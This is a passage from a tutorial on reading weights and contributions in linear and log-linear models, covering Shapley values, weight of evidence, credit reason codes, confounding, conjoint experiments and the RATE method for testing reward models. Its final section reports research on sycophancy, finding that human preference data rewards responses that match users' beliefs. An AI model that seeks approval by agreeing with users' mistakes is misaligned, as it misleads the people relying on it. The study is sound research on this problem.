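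The zero baseline is the least useful here, because it stands for an empty, wrong response. Its contributions also depend on how the developer coded the features. If the first feature were 1 for wrong responses, with a weight of −1.2 and a constant of 1.2 added to every score, all the scores would stay the same, but B's first entry would change from 0 to −1.2. The other two rows wouldn't change. Multiplying weights by raw values makes more sense when zero has a clear meaning, as in the linguists' grammars, where zero means that a word breaks no constraint.

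Explaining a score relative to an average requires choosing which cases to average. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the weights on features that depend only on the prompt, so an average over all prompts can add arbitrary contributions to the explanation. Averaging over responses to the same prompt avoids this because those features are the same for every response. A company that generates eight responses and shows the best one could compare the winner with the average of the eight.

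A comparison of two responses needs no outside baseline, because each response serves as the baseline for the other. It also explains the quantity the Bradley–Terry model was fitted to predict. Swapping the two responses changes only the sign of each contribution.

Contributions are safer to report as signed numbers than as shares of the total. Length contributes 0.9 to a difference of 0.2, so its share of B's lead would be 450%. Ignoring the signs lowers that share to 35%, but then the explanation no longer shows that correctness reduced B's lead.

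### Shapley values and correlated features

Many people explain models with Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. The calculation starts from the model's average score and reveals the features of a case one at a time. Each feature's contribution is the change in the expected score when its value is revealed, averaged over every possible order.

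Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the result for a linear model when revealing one feature doesn't alter what we expect of the others:

Shapley value = weight × (value − average value)

Revealing that B has 500 words raises the expected contribution of length from 1.2 to 1.5, whichever features were revealed before it. The Shapley value of length is therefore 0.3, as in the second row of the table, and we can calculate it without special software.

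If longer responses tend to have more headings, knowing the number of headings helps us estimate the length. Interventional Shapley values don't use this information and assume an average length until the length itself is revealed. Observational, or conditional, Shapley values update the expected length as soon as the number of headings is known.

Suppose a model scores responses only on length, with a weight of 1 per standard deviation. The number of headings has a correlation of 0.8 with length, and both follow normal curves. The two versions then give:

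| Response, in standard deviations from average | Version | Length | Headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length +1, headings +1 | Interventional | 1.0 | 0 |
| | Observational | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Length 0, headings +1 | Interventional | 0 | 0 |
| | Observational | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The second response has an average length and an average score. The observational version gives its headings a positive contribution because they led us to expect a longer response, and gives its length a negative contribution because the response is shorter than expected. This is a strange way to explain the score, since the model does not use headings.

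According to Chen and colleagues, some researchers object that observational values credit features the model doesn't use. Others object that interventional values involve running the model on impossible cases, such as a ten-word response with six headings. The second objection matters little for a linear model, because the calculation uses only the averages and the weights. Chen and colleagues argue that both versions are useful, calling interventional values "true to the model" and observational values "true to the data".

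Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear model that predicts whether a person will die within five years, fitted to health survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). Interventional values gave BMI no importance. With observational values, adding BMI to the explanation gave it some importance and reduced the importance of the other features. They suggest that this could help reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developer left out, but note that a simple correlation analysis could do the same.

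They then tested each version on a task. To test the interventional version, they fitted a logistic regression to loans from LendingClub, a lending site, and set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, in the order given by the Shapley values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional order. But this result follows from the formula, because setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly its interventional value. No other order could have lowered them faster.

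Chen and colleagues tested the observational version using real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. After they fitted a lasso, ranking the genes by observational values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because observational values gave some credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. However, they also found that an elastic net spreads credit among correlated genes even with interventional values. Someone looking for important genes could therefore fit the model with a better-suited penalty instead of changing the explanation method.

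Both versions are still used. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for example, calculates both for linear models on four prediction tasks with US census data. Neither version assigns a contribution of zero to a suppressor such as the grader's leniency.

Despite its name, the interventional version changes only the model's inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version that accounts for how changing one feature in the real world would affect the others. Calculating it requires knowing why the features are correlated. In the model that scores only length, headings one standard deviation above average get a causal value of 0.4 if using headings causes people to write more, the same as in the observational version. They get 0, as in the interventional version, if people add headings because a response is long, or if a difficult question leads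 to both headings and longer responses. The correlation is 0.8 in all three cases, so the data used to calculate the first two versions can't show which causal value is right.

### Contributions add in log-odds, not in probability

The contributions to a log-linear model's score add up in log-odds, which most people find harder to understand than probabilities. A contribution of +1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but it raises 0.95 only to 0.98 and 0.05 to 0.13. The number of percentage points a feature adds or removes therefore depends on the starting probability.

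A feature's effect on the probability also depends on the order in which we add the contributions. If we add the +0.5 for headings first, the probability that B beats A rises 12 points, from 50% to 62%. If we add the +0.9 for length first, the probability rises from 50% to 71%, and headings then add only 9 points.

Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the orders in which the features can be added. The averages are 21 points for length, 11 for headings and −27 for correctness, which add up to B's lead of 5 points over an even chance. But each figure also depends on the other features. If both responses were correct, headings would still add 0.5 to the log-odds, but they would add a different number of percentage points. It's simplest to explain the score in log-odds and give the final probability separately.

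### Weight of evidence

It is natural to read a contribution as the strength of one piece of evidence. Statisticians already have a measure of that, which the philosopher Charles Peirce described in 1878 and the statistician I. J. Good later popularised as the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, it is

woe(h : e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

Adding the weight of evidence to the log-odds of h before seeing the evidence gives the log-odds afterwards. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, use the example of a fever that doubles the odds of flu. Its weight of evidence is log 2, or 0.69, however common flu is. If 10% of patients have flu, a fever raises the chance of flu to 18%, and if 50% do, it raises the chance to 67%. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues recommend showing the starting odds separately, because people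 often neglect them.

A contribution in a logistic regression can differ from the weight of evidence even with a single feature. Suppose that 80% of patients with flu have a fever, compared with 40% of other patients. The weight of evidence is log(0.8/0.4) = 0.69 for having a fever and log(0.2/0.6) = −1.10 for not having one. Logistic regression gives fever a weight of 1.79, the difference between the two. If we multiply this weight by the raw value (1 or 0), a fever seems to add 1.79 and its absence nothing.

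Measuring contributions from the average doesn't solve the problem. If 10% of patients have flu, 44% have a fever, and a fever contributes 1.79 × (1 − 0.44) = 1.00, but its weight of evidence is 0.69. To get 0.69 for a fever and −1.10 for its absence, we would have to use a baseline of 0.613 instead of 0.44.

With several features, contributions from the right baselines equal the separate weights of evidence only if the features are independent within each class. The evidence from a fever and a cough together is

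woe(flu : fever) + woe(flu : cough, given fever)

Suppose patients with flu are equally likely to cough whether or not they have a fever, and the same is true of patients without flu. Then the second term is just the weight of evidence of a cough. A naive Bayes classifier assumes this for every feature, estimates each weight of evidence separately and adds them up. Logistic regression doesn't assume it, and adjusts the weights for any overlap between features in the data.

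Double counting occurs when the naive Bayes assumption is wrong. Suppose a clinic records fever twice, once from a thermometer and once from the patient's own report, and the two always agree. The second record adds no information. For a patient with a fever, starting from a 10% chance of flu, the models give:

| | Thermometer | Patient's report | Total | Chance of flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 31% |
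| Logistic regression with a light ridge penalty | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 18% |

Naive Bayes correctly describes each record by itself but overstates the total. With ten copies of the same record, it would give flu a probability of 99%. Logistic regression gets the probability right, but each contribution is only half the evidence that record provides alone. The mismatch is reversed for a suppressor such as the grader's leniency, which has a large negative weight in the model but a weight of evidence of zero.

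*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) begins with a naive Bayes classifier for breast tumours, with 30 measurements combined into ten groups such as radius, area and concavity. For one tumour, radius and area counted slightly against cancer, but concavity and compactness counted strongly for it, and the model predicted cancer. These weights of evidence describe the model exactly, but they describe tumours less reliably, because a larger radius nearly always means a larger area and the classifier counts the two as separate evidence.

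The 2021 paper handles overlap by calculating the evidence from each group of features given the groups before it. With the duplicate fever records, the first would get 0.69 and the second 0. This makes the total correct, but each group's contribution depends on the order, so the explanation should include the order used. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine learning practitioners who had used their tool. Most could answer questions with it, but some struggled with the idea of prior probabilities.

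### Credit scorecards and reason codes

Lenders have long had to use contributions to explain scores to the public. A credit scorecard is typically a logistic regression whose log-odds are rescaled into points. If every 20 points doubles the odds of repayment, one point equals 0.035 in log-odds, and an applicant 30 points below the pass mark has odds 2.8 times lower than one exactly on it.

When a lender rejects an applicant, it looks for the factors on which the applicant lost the most points and reports them with standard phrases known as reason codes. Points lost have to be measured from something, however. Suppose the pass mark is 200 and an applicant scores 170:

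| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 45 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Card balances | 30 | 48 | 52 | 60 |
| Age of oldest account | 20 | 34 | 36 | 75 |
| Recent applications | 25 | 37 | 38 | 40 |
| Income | 50 | 34 | 36 | 50 |
| Total | 170 | 203 | 232 | 315 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant lost most on card balances (18 points) and the age of the oldest account (14). Compared with all applicants, the applicant lost most on payment history (25) and card balances (22). Compared with the maximum, the applicant lost most on the age of the oldest account (55) and payment history (45). A lender that gives two reasons could therefore give any of three pairs for the same decision.

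US rules accept the first two baselines. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a rejection. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the implementing regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, allows lenders to compare an applicant with people at or slightly above the pass mark, or with all applicants. It also allows any method that produces substantially similar results. Measuring from the maximum would need to meet that test, and in this example it might not. The baseline just above the pass mark seems to explain a rejection better, because it compares the applicant with people who were accepted.

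Comparing an applicant with all applicants gives the interventional Shapley value in points. Observational Shapley values look hard to reconcile with the rules, because the CFPB says the reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored. Lenders must also disclose the actual reasons even when their link to creditworthiness isn't clear to the applicant, as with "age of automobile".

A notice needs little detail and can say "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. The number of reasons isn't fixed, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose up to four key factors behind a credit score they used, or five if one is the number of inquiries about the applicant. Listing these factors doesn't satisfy the duty to explain the rejection itself.

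Duplicate features can hide a reason. If the lender replaced payment history with three nearly identical factors, the 25-point loss relative to all applicants would become a loss of about 8 points on each. Payment history would fall from first place to fourth, and a lender that gave three reasons would leave it out, although the CFPB says that lenders may not omit a principal reason. Adding up the losses on related factors before ranking them would avoid this.

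The CFPB withdrew two circulars containing some of its more detailed guidance on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with notices for decisions based on complex algorithms. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned that ticking reasons on the CFPB's sample form is enough only if they are specific and are the principal reasons for the decision. The withdrawals did not repeal the Act or the regulation, and as of August 2026 the official interpretation still contained the requirements described above.

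EU law requires a fuller explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to deal with someone.

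In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU said what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

Even if the statement was accurate, equal weights would not have explained her result, because contributions also depend on her data and the baseline. The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed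 the result. For a scorecard, that could mean telling the applicant that 18 more points for card balances would still have left her at 188, below the pass mark of 200. This describes the scorecard's arithmetic but isn't necessarily good advice on what to change.

A company can't avoid giving an explanation just by claiming its formula is a trade secret. The court said the company must show the disputed information to the authority or court handling the case, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. An Austrian rule that generally denied access to trade secrets was incompatible with this case-by-case approach.

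### Do people use a small linear model well?

Giving people a correct explanation doesn't guarantee they will make better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments, in which a total of 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression.

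In the first experiment, each of 1,250 people saw one of two models, with or without its weights, or no model. One model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while the other used eight features. All participants saw the same information about the apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose nearly all the apartments so that the two models' rounded predictions agreed. Any differences between the groups therefore came from how the model was presented. After practising on ten apartments, the participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve more, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

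People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. People who saw all eight weights guessed less accurately than the groups that saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this in an analysis they had not planned, but it also appeared in their second experiment.

Understanding the small model better didn't lead people to follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, the estimates of people who saw the two weights were about as far from the model's predictions as those of people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. People with any of the models did better than people without one, but on average they would have done even better by accepting the model's predictions unchanged.

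The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a mistake. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. They therefore valued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. People who saw the weights corrected this prediction less than people who didn't, although the weights showed where the error came from. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the size of the correction didn't differ significantly between the groups. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, produced the same pattern.

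Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the unusual combination of rooms. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw a model, and those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. This comparison is weak evidence, because the third experiment also had a shorter practice phase and no longer showed the unusual apartments last.

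The fourth experiment was a better test because it randomly assigned some people to see a message pointing out the unusual apartments. People who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the model when there was no message, but the difference essentially disappeared when there was one. A lender or developer who shows contributions to decision-makers could also flag combinations of features that are rare in the training data, since a linear model's contributions look just as orderly for an unusual case as for an ordinary one.

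## Reading a weight as the effect of changing a feature

Contributions explain a score that a model has already given, but people also use weights to predict what a change would do. If headings have a weight of 0.5, someone might predict that adding headings to a response would raise its score by 0.5. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it again. Someone might also predict that adding headings would make people more likely to choose the response, but the model's accuracy in predicting choices isn't enough to establish this.

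### When other features move too

In a linear score, changing one feature has exactly the effect that its weight implies, provided that the other features stay the same. Response A in the small reward model is correct, has 200 words and no headings, and scores 1.8. If a developer changes the headings feature from 0 to 1 in the software, the score rises to 2.3. But a writer who adds headings to the text will probably add other words too, such as a sentence to introduce each part. If the response grows to 300 words, the score rises by

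0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.8

and reaches 2.6. The model's probability that A beats B then goes from 0.45 to 0.65, while the weight on headings alone would take it only to 0.57.

To predict the effect of telling writers to use headings, we therefore need to know how much text they would add. The weights don't contain that information, and, as with causal Shapley values, we can't infer it from the correlation between headings and length.

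Some weights describe the effect of a change that nobody can make. In the model with two measures of length, the weight on words could be −1.0, which means that adding words while holding tokens fixed would lower the score. But no writer can add words without adding tokens, and adding both still raises the score.

### Confounding and mediation

Predicting what people would do is harder. Suppose that annotators care only about accuracy, and that every comparison is between a response with headings and one without. Careful writers tend to use headings, so the response with headings is more accurate in 60% of pairs, less accurate in 20%, and equally accurate in the rest. Annotators pick the more accurate response 80% of the time and split evenly when there is no difference. The response with headings then wins

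0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 62%

of the time. A Bradley–Terry model with headings as its only feature would give them a weight of 0.49, although adding headings to a response wouldn't win it a single extra vote.

The writer's care is a confounder because it affects both the feature and the outcome, which creates an association between them. If the developer adds a feature for which response is more accurate, accuracy gets a weight of 1.39 and headings get 0. The developer can do this only if someone has measured accuracy.

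Adding a feature can also remove part of the effect we want to measure. If headings lead writers to write more, and people like longer responses, then headings work partly through length, which makes length a mediator. Suppose the weights of 0.5 and 0.3 were the true effects on people's choices. The total effect of telling writers to use headings would be 0.8, of which 0.3 comes through length, but a model that includes length gives headings a weight of only 0.5, the direct effect. Estimating the total effect requires including accuracy in the model and leaving out length, but the comparisons alone can't show which of the two is the confounder and which is the mediator.

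### The Table 2 fallacy

The second table of a medical paper often lists the regression weight or odds ratio for every variable. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) warned against interpreting every row as the same kind of effect. One paper they criticised studied whether violence at work leads people to use psychiatric drugs. It listed the result for violence alongside results for gender, age, education and income, without explaining that these other results might need a different interpretation.

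Their main example is a hypothetical study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke over the next ten years. They assume that age affects smoking, HIV infection and stroke, and that smoking affects HIV infection and stroke. The regression has to include age and smoking because both confound the effect of HIV. If nothing else is going on, the three weights mean different things:

- The weight on HIV is its total effect on the log-odds of a stroke.
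- The weight on smoking leaves out any effect that smoking has by making HIV infection more likely.
- The weight on age leaves out any effect that comes through smoking or HIV.

Suppose HIV doubles the risk of a stroke, and smoking multiplies it by 1.5 among people with the same HIV status. If 10% of non-smokers and 20% of smokers become infected, smoking multiplies the risk by 1.5 × 1.2/1.1, or about 1.64, in total. A reader who took the 1.5 as the total effect would underestimate the harm.

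One weight in a model can also be an effect while another is not. Westreich and Greenland add an unmeasured factor, such as stress, that affects both smoking and stroke. The weight on HIV is still correct, because stress affects infection only through smoking, which is in the model. But stress now confounds the weight on smoking.

The weight on age is wrong too, even though age and stress are unrelated. Suppose that half the people of every age are stressed. Among young people, 10% of the relaxed and 50% of the stressed smoke; among older people, 50% and 90% do. Then 83% of young smokers are stressed, compared with 64% of older smokers. Among non-smokers, the figures are 36% and 17%. Comparing young and old people with the same smoking habits, as the regression does, therefore means comparing a more stressed group with a less stressed one, so age seems less dangerous than it is. Epidemiologists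 call smoking a collider here, because age and stress both affect it.

Westreich and Greenland suggest fitting a separate model for each total effect. For smoking, the model would include age and leave out HIV. If stress matters and nobody has measured it, none of these models will give the right answer. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (2025), a guide for stroke researchers, advises against even reporting the weights on variables that a study includes only for adjustment.

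### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case in which a misread weight could have killed people. In the mid-1990s, a large US project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

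A less accurate method in the same project produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In talk slides, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home patients whom intensive care was saving.

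The learned weight could be far from the one the hospital needs, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 11% of patients without asthma die wherever they are treated. Among patients with asthma, 6% die in intensive care and 25% would die at home, and doctors send 95% to intensive care. About 7% of patients with asthma then die, so a logistic regression with asthma as its only feature gives asthma a weight of −0.5. To decide whom to send home, the hospital needs a weight of +1.0.

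The −0.5 is a total effect of asthma, including how doctors respond to it, but the hospital needs the effect with treatment held fixed. In the smoking example, by contrast, the regression gave a direct effect and readers wanted the total. Adding a feature for intensive care might not solve the hospital's problem. Doctors tend to send the sickest patients there, so the weight on intensive care would be confounded by how ill patients were.

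The project's researchers decided that neural networks were too risky for patients and used logistic regression instead. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a network, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns it had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network could have learned to send them home. The logistic regression had learned the same asthma pattern, but its users could see the negative weight and set it to zero or a positive number.

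Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible additive model to records of 14,199 patients from the same project. It replaced each weight with a curve and added ten terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but said this needed further investigation.

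Because the model was readable, people could notice these patterns and edit them. But the model couldn't explain them, and people's knowledge of asthma care came from outside it. The model also couldn't supply the correct weight, because the data contained few asthma patients who had gone without intensive care. Setting the weight to zero would still treat asthma as adding no risk. Deleting the feature and refitting could be worse, because refitting could shift part of the negative weight onto wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are also in the model.

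Testing on held-out patients wouldn't reveal the problem either, since those patients received the same care. Correcting the weight would probably make the model look less accurate. Caruana (2022) points out that the uncorrected model works well for health insurers, who need to predict deaths under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

### Weights that change without confounding

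If adding a feature to a logistic regression changes the other weights, that doesn't prove confounding, although many researchers check for confounding this way. As Mood warned, leaving out a feature can shrink the other weights even when it is unrelated to the other features. Morris, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials*, show this with a trial of 40 people, 20 from each of two groups with very different prospects. Within each group, ten people get the treatment and ten don't.

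| | Probability without treatment | Probability with treatment | Difference | Odds ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 9 | 2.20 |
| Group B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 9 | 2.20 |
| Both together | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 1.69 |

In a logistic regression, the treatment's weight is the logarithm of its odds ratio. The weight is 2.20 when the regression includes the group and 1.69 when it leaves the group out. The treatment is perfectly balanced between the groups and has the same odds ratio in both, so neither confounding nor a difference in effect between the groups can explain the change.

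This happens because averaging probabilities is different from averaging log-odds. The average log-odds of the two groups rise from −1.10 to 1.10, a difference of 2.20. But the average probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, whose log-odds are −0.85 and 0.85, a difference of 1.69. Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible. Differences in probability are collapsible, so the difference is 0.4 in every row.

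Morris and colleagues stress that neither odds ratio is biased. The 9 compares people within the same group, while the 5.4 compares whole populations split evenly between the two groups. If group A were three times as large as group B, the 5.4 would become 6. According to *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026), no weighting of the within-group odds ratios gives the overall one, which has to be computed from the overall probabilities.

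The gap between the within-group and overall odds ratios is smaller when the groups are more alike. If treatment raises the probability of the outcome from 0.3 to 0.5 in one group and from 0.5 to 0.7 in an equally large one, the odds ratio is 2.33 within each group and 2.25 overall. Adding another feature that predicts the outcome would usually change the within-group figure again.

*Rothman diagrams* (2023) notes that non-collapsibility pulls the overall odds ratio towards 1 but never past it. So if adding a feature changes the sign of a weight, and the dataset is large enough to rule out chance, we should look for another cause, such as confounding or an effect that differs between groups.

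One way around the problem is to report a difference in probability. Morris and colleagues describe a method called standardisation, which uses the fitted model to predict everyone's outcome with the treatment and then without it, and takes the difference between the two averages. In the trial, this difference is 0.4 whether or not the model includes the group. An analyst could do the same for headings in a preference model, but the result would be an effect on people only if nothing confounded the weight on headings.

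### Assigning features at random

Random assignment removes confounding. If a coin toss decides which responses have headings, careful writers can't use them more often than careless ones.

*Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) applies this idea to conjoint experiments, a type of survey that market researchers have used since the 1970s. People choose between invented profiles that differ in several ways at once. In one experiment, 311 people each saw six pairs of candidates for US president, with random values for eight attributes, including religion, income, age and military service. There were 186,624 possible candidates, but people rated only 3,466, so the experiment couldn't measure how popular each one would be.

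Hainmueller and colleagues instead estimate the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of each attribute. This is the change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute changes from one value to another, averaged over the profile's other attributes and all the attributes of its opponent. For income, the definition works as follows:

1. Take a rich candidate and an opponent, each with particular attributes, and find the probability that people choose the rich candidate.
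2. Find the same probability for a poor candidate who is otherwise identical, against the same opponent, and subtract it from the first.
3. Repeat this for every combination of the other attributes, and average the differences according to how often each combination occurs.

Nobody can observe the same choice twice, once with a candidate rich and once with that candidate poor. But because researchers assign incomes at random, the share of rich candidates who win minus the share of poor candidates who win is an unbiased estimate of the AMCE. The coefficient on income in an ordinary linear regression gives the same estimate. The estimate is unbiased even if people don't add up attributes as a log-linear model does. This assumes that a person's choice between two candidates doesn't depend on the pairs they saw before or on which candidate appears first. Researchers can partly test both assumptions.

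The AMCE depends on which profiles the experiment includes. Suppose people choose between responses exactly as the small reward model predicts, all responses are the same length, and half have headings. If half are correct, independently of whether they have headings, the AMCE of headings is 10.6 percentage points. If all are correct, it is 12.2 points, because headings affect choices more when the responses are otherwise equal. The weight on headings is 0.5 in both cases. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend making every combination of attributes equally likely unless there is a strong reason not to, and always reporting the distribution used.

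Experimenters sometimes have to rule out absurd combinations of features. A second experiment, on immigration, excluded doctors without a college education. This made doctors more educated on average than the other immigrants in the survey, so the analysis has to compare professions among people with the same education and then average the results. Nobody randomly assigned the features of responses in existing preference datasets, so a weight fitted to those datasets may partly reflect the effects of other, correlated features.

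### Rewriting responses to test a reward model

A developer can study what a reward model rewards without surveying anyone, because the model will score any text. However, a neural reward model has no separate input for headings or tone that the developer could switch on and off. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) therefore prompt a language model to change only one attribute of each response, and then compare the rewards. This tests the whole model from text to reward, unlike activation patching, which changes numbers inside the network.

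The simplest alternative is to compare the average reward of existing responses that have the attribute with the average of those that don't. This comparison is confounded too. If negative film reviews contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes typos will seem to penalize negativity.

Rewriting keeps the subject and most of the content the same, but the rewriter also makes unrequested changes. To measure the resulting bias, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to change how each review began, and it also corrected the typos. In one example with typos in 30% of the words, the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, so starting with a vowel seemed to lower the reward by 2.0 points.

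RATE corrects for this by using a second rewrite that restores the original attribute, then comparing the two rewrites. The second rewrite of this review again started with a vowel but had no typos, and it scored −5.6. The difference between the two scores is 0, which is the right answer. As Reber and colleagues added more typos across the whole dataset, RATE's estimate stayed close to zero, while the estimates from single rewrites and simple averages moved further from it.

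Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the correct average effect under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the effect of everything else. The small reward model shows what happens when the first assumption fails. Suppose it also gives 0.4 points for correct spelling, and that the rewriter always fixes the spelling. When it adds headings it also adds 100 words, and when it removes headings it takes those words out. For a badly spelled response without headings:

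| Version | Score compared with the original |
|---|---|
| Original | 0 |
| Rewritten with headings | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.2 |
| Rewritten again without headings | 0.4 |

The weight on headings is 0.5, but a single rewrite gives an effect of 1.2 and RATE gives 0.8. RATE has removed the effect of spelling but not of length, so 0.8 is correct only if we count the extra words as part of adding headings. Reber and colleagues recommend reading the rewrites and refining the instructions until the rewrites change the intended attribute. For instance, when they asked for a more negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewrite described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size".

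In a second test, the reward model was a classifier of positive and negative reviews. Length should have had almost no effect on its scores. As the positive reviews in the dataset were made longer and the negative ones shorter, the simple averages suggested a growing effect of length. RATE's estimate stayed near zero, and the single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted downwards.

Reber and colleagues then tested several leading reward models. Simple averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. They suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards long responses may be mostly an artefact of simple averages. The developers of one of the models had tried to remove several biases from an earlier model, including one towards length. By RATE's estimates, they had reduced the length bias less than it seemed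 and might have made the model penalise complexity.

Eight examples in the paper show how much the second rewrite matters. They are randomly chosen answers to everyday questions, scored by a reward model called ArmoRM before and after GPT-4o changed their length. Most of the answers score around 0.1. On average, the longer version scores 0.019 higher than the shorter one with single rewrites, but only 0.002 higher with RATE. One answer, typed mostly in lower case, rose from 0.117 to 0.155 when GPT-4o lengthened it, but fell only to 0.147 when GPT-4o shortened it again. Most of the gain therefore came from something both rewrites shared, probably tidier writing.

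Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect of length, and even the full results apply only to the kind of text that GPT-4o adds to make an answer longer. A reward model might ignore padding but reward an expert's extra detail. The effect can also differ between adding an attribute to responses that lack it and removing it from those that have it, so Reber and colleagues estimate these two effects both separately and together.

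Double rewriting is cheap enough for routine use, at about $60 for 25,000 film reviews. But it measures only how the reward model responds, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show how a chatbot trained on those rewards will behave. It also doesn't show what people want, which researchers could study by asking annotators to choose between the two rewrites of each response.

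## Using fitted weights to describe what people prefer

Researchers can also study what people want without rewriting any responses, by fitting a log-linear model to comparisons that people have already made. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a list of named features, or have an algorithm find them.
2. Score both responses in every pair on each feature.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the choice from the differences between the scores.
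4. Report each weight with an interval, preferably converted into a win rate.

Suppose exactly one response in each of 1,000 pairs has headings, and people choose that response 560 times. With no other features in the model, the weight on headings is log(0.56/0.44) = 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.37. Headings multiply the odds of being chosen by exp(0.24), or 1.27. The win rate is 56%, with an interval from 53% to 59%. If only ten annotators made all the choices, this interval would probably be too narrow, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Resampling whole annotators would give a more realistic interval.

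### Choosing the features by hand

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) uses this procedure to examine whether human feedback encourages chatbots to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user's mistakes. The data were 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic built from crowd workers' choices. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and each feature got a value of +1, 0 or −1.

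The fitted model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, roughly from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

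The result for matching beliefs combines two features, one for beliefs the user stated and one for beliefs the user only implied. The estimates of their weights had a correlation of −0.3, the strongest of any pair. As with words and tokens, the combined effect is therefore more reliable than either weight alone.

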